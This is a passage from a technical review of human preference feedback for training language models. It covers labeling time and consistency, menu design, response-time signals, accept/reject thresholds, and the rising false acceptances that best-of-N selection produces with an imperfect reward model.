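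Most timing studies compare pairwise judgments with ratings. In *JudgmentBench*, the largest recent such study on language-model outputs, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge model-written legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Each lawyer scored the three documents against a detailed list of criteria for some tasks and compared them in all three possible pairs for others. The median time was 1.92 minutes per pair and 4.73 minutes per score. Lawyers ranked the better document higher 66.9% of the time when judging pairs, compared with 54.2% when scoring.

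This advantage is smaller than it looks. The three pairs reuse the same three documents, so a lawyer who reached the last pair had already read both of its documents, and 1.92 minutes understates the time a fresh pair takes. The better documents also tended to be longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 follow-up comparisons, they estimated that about two-thirds of the pair judgments' advantage over chance was associated with length, so the quicker judgments may partly be judgments of length.

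On easier tasks the time difference shrinks. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found that people took 25 seconds per comparison of animated gestures when judging pairs and 31 seconds when using rating scales. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference on a task that took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the captions. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found that judging a single pair was quick, but judging every possible pair took longer than any other technique, because N items make N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

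### Longer lists

No published study appears to have timed both top-k and full rankings of the same language-model answers, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence to estimate how much longer a full ranking takes.

The closest evidence on list length comes from translation. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in Japanese translations and score each one from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. The translators did not rank them. Disagreement is the average difference between two people's scores for the same translation.

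| Translations shown | Seconds per translated segment | Disagreement between people | Disagreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

The large drop in time per translation when a screen shows two translations instead of one suggests that the simple model omits the time to read the source text, or in human feedback the prompt. If that explains the whole drop, the source takes about 45 seconds per segment and each translation about 33. Four translations on one screen should then take 44 seconds each, but they took 59, so something about longer lists added 15 seconds per translation.

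Zouhar and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that three is the best number of items to show at once. For social-media posts, two at a time was faster than three (39.2 seconds against 55.7), and translators were most consistent with their own judgments when they saw four. The study suggests that judgments don't necessarily get noisier as the number rises from one to four, but it provides no support for rankings of nine. Six translators who were asked how many translations they could handle at once answered two, two, three, three, three and four.

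Evidence on full rankings comes from budget votes. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) assigned about 1,800 online participants to one of six ballot formats, with 10 or 20 projects. Approving a few favourite projects was fastest, and participants found it easier than ranking every project. But the survey *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes the times as similar for every format except ranking by value for money, which took much longer. Participants who ranked were best at recalling their own votes. The study didn't directly test top-k rankings, because approving a few projects leaves them unordered, but its results don't suggest that fully ranking short items is prohibitively slow.

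Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, examined 124 real budget ballots and found that voters spent longer on ballots with more projects or more choices to make. They did not abandon these ballots more often, as they might have if the extra work had tired them. But these voters cared about the outcome and voted once, so someone paid to judge menus all day may behave differently.

Best–worst choices can require fewer judgments than ratings without reducing the amount of reading. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) puts the number of four-item menus needed for reliable scores at about twice the number of items. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the method with ratings of how positive or negative terms are. With N terms, 3N best–worst judgments were as reliable as 10N ratings. But each best–worst judgment involves reading four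 terms, so labelers read 12N terms instead of 10N. That trade-off works very well for single terms but probably poorly for page-long answers.

### How consistent the judgments are

A fast judgment is of little use if the labeler would reverse it a week later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their judgments of pairs of answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. If all the pairs were equally hard, 68.0% agreement would mean that a single judgment matches the person's own leaning about 80% of the time. The researchers also removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other irregularities, so the labelers made 18% more judgments than the study kept.

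The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, a little less often than the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another. These rates depend heavily on how close the answers are, so they are weak evidence of which format is better.

A fairer test gives people the same items in both formats, as *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did with 612 pairs of images, converting each person's ratings into preferences. Agreement was modestly higher for direct choices, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 compared with 0.306 for converted ratings (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) give the usual explanation in *Reward Learning with Trees*, that a rater has to keep an absolute scale in mind and the scale drifts.

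Yes-or-no labels take one click, but they can be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). A developer who wants dependable yes-or-no labels may need several people to read and judge each answer.

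### Choosing which menus to show

A developer can also learn more from the same labeling effort by choosing menus carefully. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) does this for rankings using optimal design, the branch of statistics that deals with such choices. It describes each answer by a list of numerical features and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them, so the learner only has to estimate the weights.

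Let $z_{jk}$ be the difference between the features of answers j and k. Comparing the two answers gives information about the weights in the direction of $z_{jk}$. The method looks for the probabilities $\pi(S)$ of showing each menu S that maximize

$$\log\det \sum_{S} \pi(S) \sum_{(j,k)\in S} z_{jk} z_{jk}^{\top}.$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Menus increase the determinant more when they cover directions the other menus miss, and a developer can compute it before labeling begins.

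The main obstacle is the number of possible menus, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 answers from 100. At each step, the algorithm, DopeWolfe, draws a random batch of menus, finds the one in that batch that would add the most information, and shifts some probability to it. On a problem with 161,700 possible menus, about 100 steps were enough and took under three minutes.

On three datasets of questions with candidate answers, the chosen menus led to more accurate rankings than random menus did. Thekumparampil and colleagues report order-of-magnitude savings in sample size in some cases, such as on the Nectar dataset. However, one set of experiments used labels generated by a formula, and the other used fixed rankings with no noise. Neither counted the labeler's time. The method for choosing menus also ignores how lopsided a comparison is. It would favour comparing the bathroom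 answers A and D if their features differ a lot, even though their utility gap of 3 makes the outcome so predictable that the comparison carries less than a fifth of the information of an even match.

Choosing pairs at random can be hard to beat. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), where a language model did the judging, training on random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, compared with 0.036 for the selection rule named after the UltraFeedback dataset.

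### Response time as a sign of strength

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time a labeler takes may indicate how strong the preference is. A labeling tool can record this time without extra work for the labeler. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to learn the size of utility gaps.

Raw times aren't comparable between people, since some simply read faster. ResponseRank therefore groups comparisons, for example by labeler, and uses only the order of the times within each group. It ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and treats this as a Plackett–Luce ranking. The items in the ranking are whole comparisons, and the "utility" of comparison i is the gap $s_i$ between the winner's score and the loser's. An artificial item with a fixed score of 0 goes at the bottom, which pushes every gap to be positive. For n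 comparisons, the probability is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

With one comparison in the group, this is just the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(s_1)$.

Suppose a labeler prefers A to D after 4 seconds and A to B after 15. If the true gaps are 3 and 1, that order has a 62% probability, compared with 11% for the reverse. The times suggest that B is better than D, although the labeler never compared them.

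In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. On MultiPref, a dataset of real judgments by 227 crowdworkers, response time didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were misleading because workers also had to state the strength of their preference, choose categories and write justifications. Using the stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

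Agreement between annotators was a better signal. When ResponseRank ordered comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, the score rose by 3.0 points, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary fit. A developer who already has four judgments per pair can get this gain without collecting more. One who has a single judgment per pair would need 2.8 times as many judgments (four for each of 70% of the pairs).

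### Adding an accept/reject question

Judging whether a page-long answer is acceptable takes a labeler over two minutes if they have to read it first, and perhaps a few seconds if they have just ranked it. The best evidence on how much time extra questions add after reading comes from CH-Wang and colleagues. Their full procedure asked annotators to choose between two answers, highlight what they liked and disliked in both, and tick reasons for each highlight. It took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than just choosing an answer.

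Annotators made about ten highlights per pair and ticked about 40 boxes, more than anyone could do in the extra 36 seconds. Unless the two timings come from different mixes of people and items, annotators must have done much of the marking during time they would otherwise have spent reading and thinking. Either way, an accept/reject button takes far fewer clicks.

The added question may take more thought, though. A labeler can see that A beats D on the bathroom menu without checking whether A's method is safe. Research on conjoint analysis, a survey method that infers what buyers value from their choices among products, suggests that the added question brings in new considerations. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues had people choose their favourite product and then say whether they would buy it. People took their budget into account only when answering the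 second question. A 2026 talk on this format, *A Comparison of Alternative Price Specifications in Conjoint Analysis* by Hung, Liu and Brazell, reports a 30% gain in estimation efficiency. If a similar gain held for long answers at CH-Wang's 9% extra time, it would easily justify the extra time, but nobody has measured both in one setting.

Absolute standards can also be slow to apply. Fairstein and colleagues tested a ballot that asked people to approve every project above a set value, and it took longer than ranking all the projects. The threshold was unfamiliar, 10 points on a scale where all the projects together were worth 100. "Would you accept this answer?" is a more natural question, but a vague standard could also slow labelers down.

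Judging which answers are acceptable takes less work once the labeler has ranked them. If the labeler is consistent, every answer ranked above an acceptable one is also acceptable, so they only have to say where in the ranking the acceptable answers end. A ranking of four answers has five possible cutoffs, and the tool can find the right one with at most three yes-or-no questions if it always asks about an answer near the middle of those still undecided. A ranking of nine takes at most four questions.

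An optional flag takes even less effort. The CoVal dataset, which OpenAI released to study the values behind people's preferences, uses one. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reports that each person ranks four answers and may flag any of them as unacceptable. The study counts every unflagged answer as approved. But a missing flag may also mean that the person didn't bother, so a required click gives a clearer record and takes very little time.

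In *Two new features in Discrete choice experiments to improve willingness-to-pay estimation*, Schlereth and Skiera (2017) put all the forced choices in one block and all the "would you buy it?" questions in another, and use an algorithm to pick fewer but more informative purchase questions. Separate blocks reduce the influence of the other options on the screen. A short list of product features is quick to reread in the second block, but a labeler judging long answers would have to read everything again. Asking both questions on the same screen avoids this rereading. However, unless the tool records the time of the preference click separately, the extra question could make response time unreliable as a signal, as the additional questions in MultiPref may have done.

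## What an accept/reject judgment adds to comparisons

A mark showing where the acceptable answers in a ranking end lets a learner see which answers are acceptable. The learner can't get this information from rankings alone, however long they are and however many people provide them.

### The level that rankings leave open

Suppose the utility of every answer to prompt $x$ rises by the same amount, $g(x)$. The labeler's noisy value for each answer also rises by $g(x)$, so the order of the answers stays the same. This holds for any distribution of the noise. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the proof for Plackett–Luce, where the added amount cancels out of every pick:

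$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{r(x,y_i)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

Winner-only and top-k records are parts of a ranking, so the added amount leaves them unchanged too.

Suppose the acceptability threshold for the bathroom prompt is 0.5. The margins of A, B, C and D (their utilities minus the threshold) are then 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Suppose another user asks how to make a drain cleaner stronger, and all four answers suggest dangerous mixtures, with margins of −1.5, −2.5, −3.5 and −4.5. The gaps between answers are the same on both menus, so labelers would rank the answers from best to worst 31% of the time on each. However many rankings we collected, we couldn't tell from them that the best answer is acceptable on the first menu but dangerous on the second.

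Developers have mostly been able to ignore this. The same paper proves that adding $g(x)$ to the reward doesn't change which language model maximizes the usual training objective, because the reward of every answer to a prompt changes by the same amount. The absolute level of the reward matters when a system has to decide whether an answer is good enough to give.

The information an accept/reject judgment adds can also matter when training an agent that takes many steps. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that if people compare short clips of behaviour by their total reward, their preferences may not identify a reward that leads to the right behaviour when a task can vary in length. For example, adding 2 points to the reward for each step doesn't affect a comparison between clips of equal length. But an agent that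 was losing a point per step, and so had a reason to finish quickly, would now gain a point per step and have a reason to delay.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparisons across prompts remove most of this freedom. If a labeler compares answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with answer $y'$ to prompt $x'$, the added amounts cancel only if $g(x) = g(x')$. If such comparisons link all the prompts, $g$ must be the same for every prompt, which leaves one unknown constant.

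*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves that a neural-network reward model can recover the true reward up to an additive constant. The proof doesn't require the two compared answers to share a prompt, and the paper finds no inherent advantage in requiring it. The error bound also implies that labelers should compare answers of similar quality, because when they almost always prefer one answer, their choices give a poor estimate of the difference in reward.

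A few accept/reject judgments would fix the remaining constant if the acceptability threshold were the same for every prompt. But people may demand much more of an answer about drug doses than of a limerick, and we can't learn how much more by comparing utilities. It is also unclear what a labeler would be judging when asked whether advice about mould is better than a limerick. If labelers compared margins, meaning how far each answer exceeds what its own prompt requires, a single constant would be enough. They would need very careful instructions to do this.

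A reward model can also seem to measure acceptability when it doesn't. Sun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict, from one answer alone, whether that answer won its comparison. If labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, the classifier's output is the probability that the answer beats another answer to that prompt, which is easy to mistake for an acceptance rate. A and the least dangerous of the four drain cleaners each beat a random rival from their own menu 85% of the time.

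### Ties and degrees of preference

Many labeling tools let people say that two answers are about equal, or that one is only slightly better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model such judgments as bands on a scale of utility differences. If the band for "about equal" extends a distance $\zeta$ either side of zero, the probability of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\zeta - \Delta) - \sigma(-\zeta - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

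"Slightly better" and "significantly better" cover progressively larger score differences. The method learns the thresholds between these labels from the data. Because the thresholds apply to differences, $g(x)$ still cancels. With $\zeta = 0.5$, two answers with equal scores tie 24% of the time, whether both are good or both are dangerous.

Graded judgments still help estimate the gaps. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, and they found that including some tied pairs improved the reward model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built two older statistical models of ties into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Their versions could train on tied pairs without the performance loss these pairs cause in ordinary DPO.

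Ties and "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena behave differently. Ties are most common between models of similar strength. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and the estimated strength of the preference between the two models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked pairs of models whose versions never changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend either. Developers who looked only at preferences and ties would have missed the change.

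### The threshold as an extra answer

Suppose a labeler judges one answer by comparing its noisy utility with a threshold that is also noisy, $c(x) + \varepsilon_0$. If both noise terms follow the Gumbel distribution, this is an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison between the answer and the threshold:

$$P(\text{accept } y \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big).$$

Rho and Lee extend this to whole menus by adapting Daniel McFadden's model of consumer choice, with "reject all" as an extra item of utility $c(x)$. Writing $d_i$ for the margin $r(x,y_i) - c(x)$ and dividing the Plackett–Luce formula through by $e^{c(x)}$ gives

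$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{d_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^m e^{d_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^m e^{d_j}}.$$

Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm leaves

$$d_i = \ln\frac{P(\text{choose } y_i)}{P(\text{reject all})}.$$

The margin is therefore the log-odds of choosing an answer over rejecting the whole menu. On the bathroom menu, labelers would choose A 56.3% of the time, B 20.7%, C 7.6% and D 2.8%, and reject everything 12.6% of the time. A's margin is the natural logarithm of 56.3/12.6, which is 1.5.

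These judgments identify the margin, but not $r$ and $c$ separately, because raising both by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. A developer who only wants to know whether an answer is acceptable doesn't need to separate them. But we can't tell from the votes alone why a margin has changed. In 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters often saw in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In Rho and Lee's model, this corresponds to a fall in the margin from 1.0 to 0.5 if the two answers are equally good and all prompts are alike. Voters may have raised their standards or begun to notice more flaws in the same answers.

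Labelers' noise sets the scale of the margin, so if the noise doubled, every estimated margin would halve but keep its sign. A positive margin means that labelers accept the answer more than half the time when they judge it alone. An answer with a margin of 0.1 therefore counts as acceptable even though labelers reject it 48% of the time.

The margin also depends on what labelers think will happen if they reject everything, such as the user getting no answer or a human expert taking over. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) warns against combining such alternatives in one outside option if they differ greatly in desirability or are only sometimes available. In its simulations, the resulting bias often reversed the inferred order of preferences. Instructions to labelers should therefore specify what happens after a rejection.

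### Precision near the threshold and far from it

Suppose two good answers have margins of 4 and 5. Labelers accept them 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so a thousand labels for each would include about 18 rejections of the first and 7 of the second. If labelers compare the two directly, 73% choose the better one. A learner needs about 4,100 accept/reject labels for each answer to estimate the gap between the margins as precisely as it could from 100 direct comparisons.

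An accept/reject label carries $p(1-p)$ units of information about an answer's margin, where $p$ is the acceptance rate. This is greatest when half of labelers accept the answer, so these labels are good for placing answers near the threshold but poor for ordering answers that nearly everyone accepts or nearly everyone rejects. For two answers with margins of 0.5 and −0.5, about 170 labels each would match 100 direct comparisons.

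Scores from AI judges are similarly coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model that scored each answer separately used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs tied. On a matched set of pairs, asking the model which answer was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its effective rate of picking the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%. An accept/reject label has only two values, so it would produce even more ties.

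### A ranking with a line in it

A labeler can give both kinds of information by ranking the acceptable answers and then stopping. If the threshold is an extra item, the labeler places it directly after the last acceptable answer. When the first k answers are acceptable, the probability of the record is

$$\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{d_i}}{1+\sum_{j=i}^{m}e^{d_j}}\right]\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=k+1}^{m}e^{d_j}}.$$

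The 1 in each denominator represents the threshold, which the labeler could have placed at that point. The last factor is the probability of placing the threshold after k answers are on the list. For the record "A, B, stop", the three factors are 56.3%, 47.4% and 54.7%, which multiply to give a probability of 14.6%. With k = 0, the formula gives the probability of "reject all". If the labeler also ranks the unacceptable answers, the probability also includes the ordinary Plackett–Luce factors for those answers.

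A fixed top-2 ranking may also be recorded as "A, B", but its likelihood has no threshold terms. Fitting the formula above to such a record, or to one from a labeler who stopped after B because they were tired, would wrongly push C and D below the threshold.

The table shows the standard errors that this model implies after 100 people judge the bathroom menu. The accept/reject row assumes a new noise draw for every label.

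| Record | A's margin | D's margin | Gap between A and B | Gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Not identified | Not identified | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Winner, with "reject all" on offer | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Accept/reject for each answer | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Acceptable answers in order, then a stop | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Full ranking with a line at the threshold | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

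Adding the accept/reject line to a full ranking identifies all four margins and makes the estimates of the gaps slightly more precise. A labeler who ranks only the acceptable answers provides almost as much information about A and B but less about C and D. "Reject all" gives the least precise estimates for D, because labelers seldom choose D and seldom reject a menu that contains A.

### One label for the menu or one for each answer

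A labeler is less likely to reject every answer on a longer menu, because there are more chances for random noise to lift an answer above the threshold. If all m answers have a margin of zero, the threshold is one of m + 1 equal items, so it ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1). Labelers would reject every answer one time in three on a menu of two such answers, and one time in ten on a menu of nine. A developer therefore can't compare raw rejection rates between menus of different sizes.

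The model's correction for menu size assumes that noise is independent across answers, but people's reactions to near-copies may rise and fall together. Some evidence for this comes from Bakshi and colleagues, who found that overall scores implied a 55% chance of one version of a model beating its sibling, while voters preferred it in 65% of 229 decisive votes. If two answers share most of their noise, the shared noise cancels when people compare them with each other but not with the threshold. Given nine near-identical answers with zero margins, labelers would reject all nine about half the time. A learner that assumed independent noise would then estimate a margin of −2.2 for each.

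Separate labels avoid this problem because each answer's acceptance rate gives its margin directly, and they cover every answer. To test a reward model, Rho and Lee convert "reject all" data into separate labels by counting the chosen answer as acceptable and every answer on a rejected menu as unacceptable. Answers that lose to another answer get no label. The conversion is sound under their model because a labeler chooses answer i with probability proportional to $e^{d_i}$ and rejects the menu with probability proportional to 1, so each answer's labels have the correct odds of acceptable to unacceptable. But on the bathroom menu, A gets a label 69% of the time and D only 15%.

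*Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* reaches a similar conclusion for people who choose without noise. One menu containing every product and an outside option reveals a person's favourite acceptable product. To learn which products are acceptable and nothing else about the person's preferences, a researcher must offer a separate choice between each product and the outside option. No set of menus can identify the best two acceptable products from a longer list without also revealing something more, such as which of the two the person prefers.

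### What rebalancing does to the threshold

Developers often rebalance a dataset when one outcome is much more common than the others. Suppose labelers reject half of all menus, and the developer randomly discards three-quarters of these rejections. The odds of choosing an answer over rejecting the menu become four times too high, so every estimated margin rises by ln 4, or 1.39. C's margin goes from −0.5 to 0.89, and the learner now classifies C as acceptable.

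Rho and Lee cite a 1977 result by Manski and Lerman for the general formula. If $Q$ is the true share of an outcome and $H$ its share after resampling, the estimated margin is

$$d_i' = d_i + \ln\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \ln\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)},$$

where 0 stands for "reject all". They conclude that developers should never rebalance such data, because doing so corrupts both the scale and the offset of the reward. That is too strong. If the developer keeps all the chosen answers at one rate, the formula adds the same constant to every margin and leaves the gaps alone. A developer who knows the rates can subtract the constant. If the rates were different for medical prompts and for poems, each group would need its own correction. Discarding every rejected menu, as the makers of HelpSteer2-Preference did, can't be corrected, because the remaining data contain no information about the threshold.

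Selecting records by the labeler's decision biases the margins. Choosing harder prompts raises the rejection rate without biasing them, because the model estimates the margins separately for each prompt. Rho and Lee recommend treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model writing the answers needs improvement.

### Older versions of the idea

Consumer researchers have long included a "none of these" option in their surveys. One drawback is that someone who chooses it doesn't reveal which product they like best. On a menu with only C and D, 55% of records would be missing this preference. The dual-response format that Hung, Liu and colleagues studied avoids the problem, because people name a favourite before they say whether they would buy it.

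A developer can also use dual-response data to test the outside-option model. If labelers use the same noisy utilities and the same noisy threshold for both questions, and the noise is independent Gumbel, then the chance of accepting the favourite doesn't depend on which answer it is. On the bathroom menu, it is always 87%. If labelers reconsider their favourite with fresh noise, they would accept A 82% of the time and D only 18%. Hung and colleagues found that people considered their budget only at the second question, which suggests that the two decisions differ.

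In approval voting, a voter approves as many candidates as they like. Some random utility models of approval voting treat the ballot as a ranking with a cutoff. If the cutoff is a level of utility, as in the formula above, the number of approvals shows how good the candidates are. Other models assume that the number of approvals is independent of the ranking. A voter who dislikes everyone might then approve as many candidates as a voter who likes everyone, and the ballots would contain no information about how good the candidates are overall.

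Calibrated label ranking, a machine learning method, is closer still. For example, a program that assigns topics to news articles might rank all possible topics together with an artificial one, and assign only those that rank above it. The program learns from pairs in which each correct topic ranks above the artificial one and each incorrect topic ranks below it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought a similar device to language models two years before Rho and Lee. Their labelers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and separately ranked pairs by harmlessness. The researchers trained a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For a pair in which $y_w$ is more harmful than $y_l$, the loss is

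$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Dai and colleagues interpret the last two terms as comparisons with a virtual answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. This amounts to ranking three items and splitting the ranking into all its pairs, which is one of the unbiased ways to split a ranking. Their threshold applies only to harm. Answer C, which just tells the user to call a professional, would be safe under this scheme, although the labeler in the example finds it unacceptable.

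### The case for cardinal feedback

Accept/reject labels are a simple kind of cardinal feedback, which is feedback about amounts as well as order. Two papers from 2025 argue that AI training needs cardinal feedback, but they focus mainly on how much better one answer is than another, not on whether either is acceptable.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two comparisons out of three, although A is far better overall. The paper proves that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always choose the best model. The proof considers two people who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more, and therefore about which model is best.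 Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm must choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

The proof assumes that people always choose the better answer. If their choices are noisy, comparisons do contain information about how much better one answer is, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, because larger gaps produce more lopsided choices. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious typo, just as nearly everyone prefers medical advice without a dangerous mistake, so a Bradley–Terry model would assign the two pairs similar gaps. This objection is strong because the consistency of people's choices may depend more on how easily they notice a difference than on how much it matters.

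Accept/reject labels would help with this example, because labelers would probably accept the text with the typo and reject the dangerous advice. But if labelers reject both a useless answer and a lethal one, the labels can't distinguish between them.

Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask how much a person would pay to replace one answer with another. Five labelers gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. The researchers then adapted DPO to fit the amounts. The results are encouraging but uneven:

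- In a small test with real labelers, the method chose the model that the labeler preferred overall 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of 401 cases.
- In a simulation, it achieved 50% higher average reward. However, it trained on exact reward differences from the same reward model that defined success, whereas DPO saw only which answer was better.
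- When both methods trained language models on the real data, they preferred the right answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by what people would pay increased the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

Even perfect data of this kind would not show whether an answer is acceptable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the utilities in their framework are unique only up to a common scale and a separate constant $b(x)$ for each prompt, which is arbitrary in the same way as $g(x)$. For example, people might pay a great deal to replace a lethal answer with a merely harmful one, though neither is acceptable.

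Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study how much a learner can lose by relying on comparisons. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step. The model can't identify the ideal strategy for every query, so it needs strategies that do well on average across many queries. A cautious strategy may have the highest average without being the best on any single query. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with n strategies, the best achievable utility can exceed the learner's by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons.

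Noise in people's choices doesn't necessarily help. If people choose answer i over answer j with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, where $u$ is utility, the factor can grow to order n. Under this rule, multiplying all the utilities for one query by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a learner can't tell which queries have the most at stake. The usual Bradley–Terry form, which uses exponentials of the utilities, lets a learner find the best policy, but Zhao and colleagues argue that developers mostly can't verify that people follow it.

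These are worst cases, and a little extra data avoids them. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of cardinal queries proportional to $\log^2 n$. They suggest that the extra data could include flags on especially poor answers, but the theorem concerns numerical feedback about utility, and they don't prove that yes-or-no flags are enough.

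Asking labelers how much they would pay to receive an answer instead of none would supply both an amount and a level. It would measure the margin directly in money, on a scale that doesn't depend on how consistent people are. A negative amount would mean that the labeler would rather receive no answer. Whitfill and Slocum asked only about replacing one answer with another, so we can't tell from their data whether people could answer this question reliably.

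## Using a learned threshold to train, select or withhold answers

A reward model trained on accept/reject judgments scores each answer by its estimated margin, so a system can check that its best answer scores above zero before returning it. This check can still pass an unacceptable answer, because every reward model overrates some answers and best-of-N sampling tends to select them.

### How more samples lead to more wrong approvals

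A false acceptance occurs when the highest-scoring answer has a positive score but isn't acceptable. For example, a language model might respond to the prompt about making a drain cleaner stronger with nothing but dangerous mixtures. If the reward model mistakenly gives 2% of them a positive score, a system that generates one answer makes a false acceptance 2% of the time. The rate rises to 28% with 16 answers and 48% with 32, because a single mistaken positive score is enough to cause a false acceptance.

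Rho and Lee show that the risk grows with N on prompts where good answers are rare enough. Once a bad answer has won with a positive score, adding another bad answer can't correct the mistake, because it either loses to the old winner or replaces it by scoring higher. Only a good answer can help, and on a hard prompt the extra samples seldom include one.

On less hopeless prompts the risk eventually falls again. Suppose 1% of the answers are good, and good answers always outscore bad ones. The chance of a false acceptance is then

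$$0.99^N\,(1-0.98^N),$$

which rises from 2% for one answer to 35% for 32, peaks at 39% for about 55, and drops to 8% for 256. This example is generous to the reward model. If the model scores a few bad answers above every good one, the risk can keep rising.

### An experiment with film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their argument on Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google. They trained it to write positive film reviews, then had it write two texts for each of 12,000 prompts taken from negative reviews. A separate sentiment classifier scored each text from −1 to 1, and texts scoring above zero counted as acceptable.

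The experiment used a simulated labeler instead of people. The labeler added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to a "reject all" option worth zero, then chose the largest. It was erratic and would reject a text with the top score 27% of the time when judging it on its own. The reward model learned from 10,000 of the labeler's choices.

On new prompts, best-of-N raised the average true score, but false acceptances also rose, from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. Rho and Lee report 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000, so 210 is probably about one prompt in ten.

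Their remedy is to generate answers in batches. After each batch, the system stops if the best answer so far scores above a cut-off. The cut-off rises as answers accumulate in the cautious version and stays at zero in the fast version. The table gives the results for a budget of 32 answers.

| Method | Acceptable, approved | Unacceptable, approved | Acceptable, not approved | Unacceptable, not approved |
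|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cut-off at zero | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
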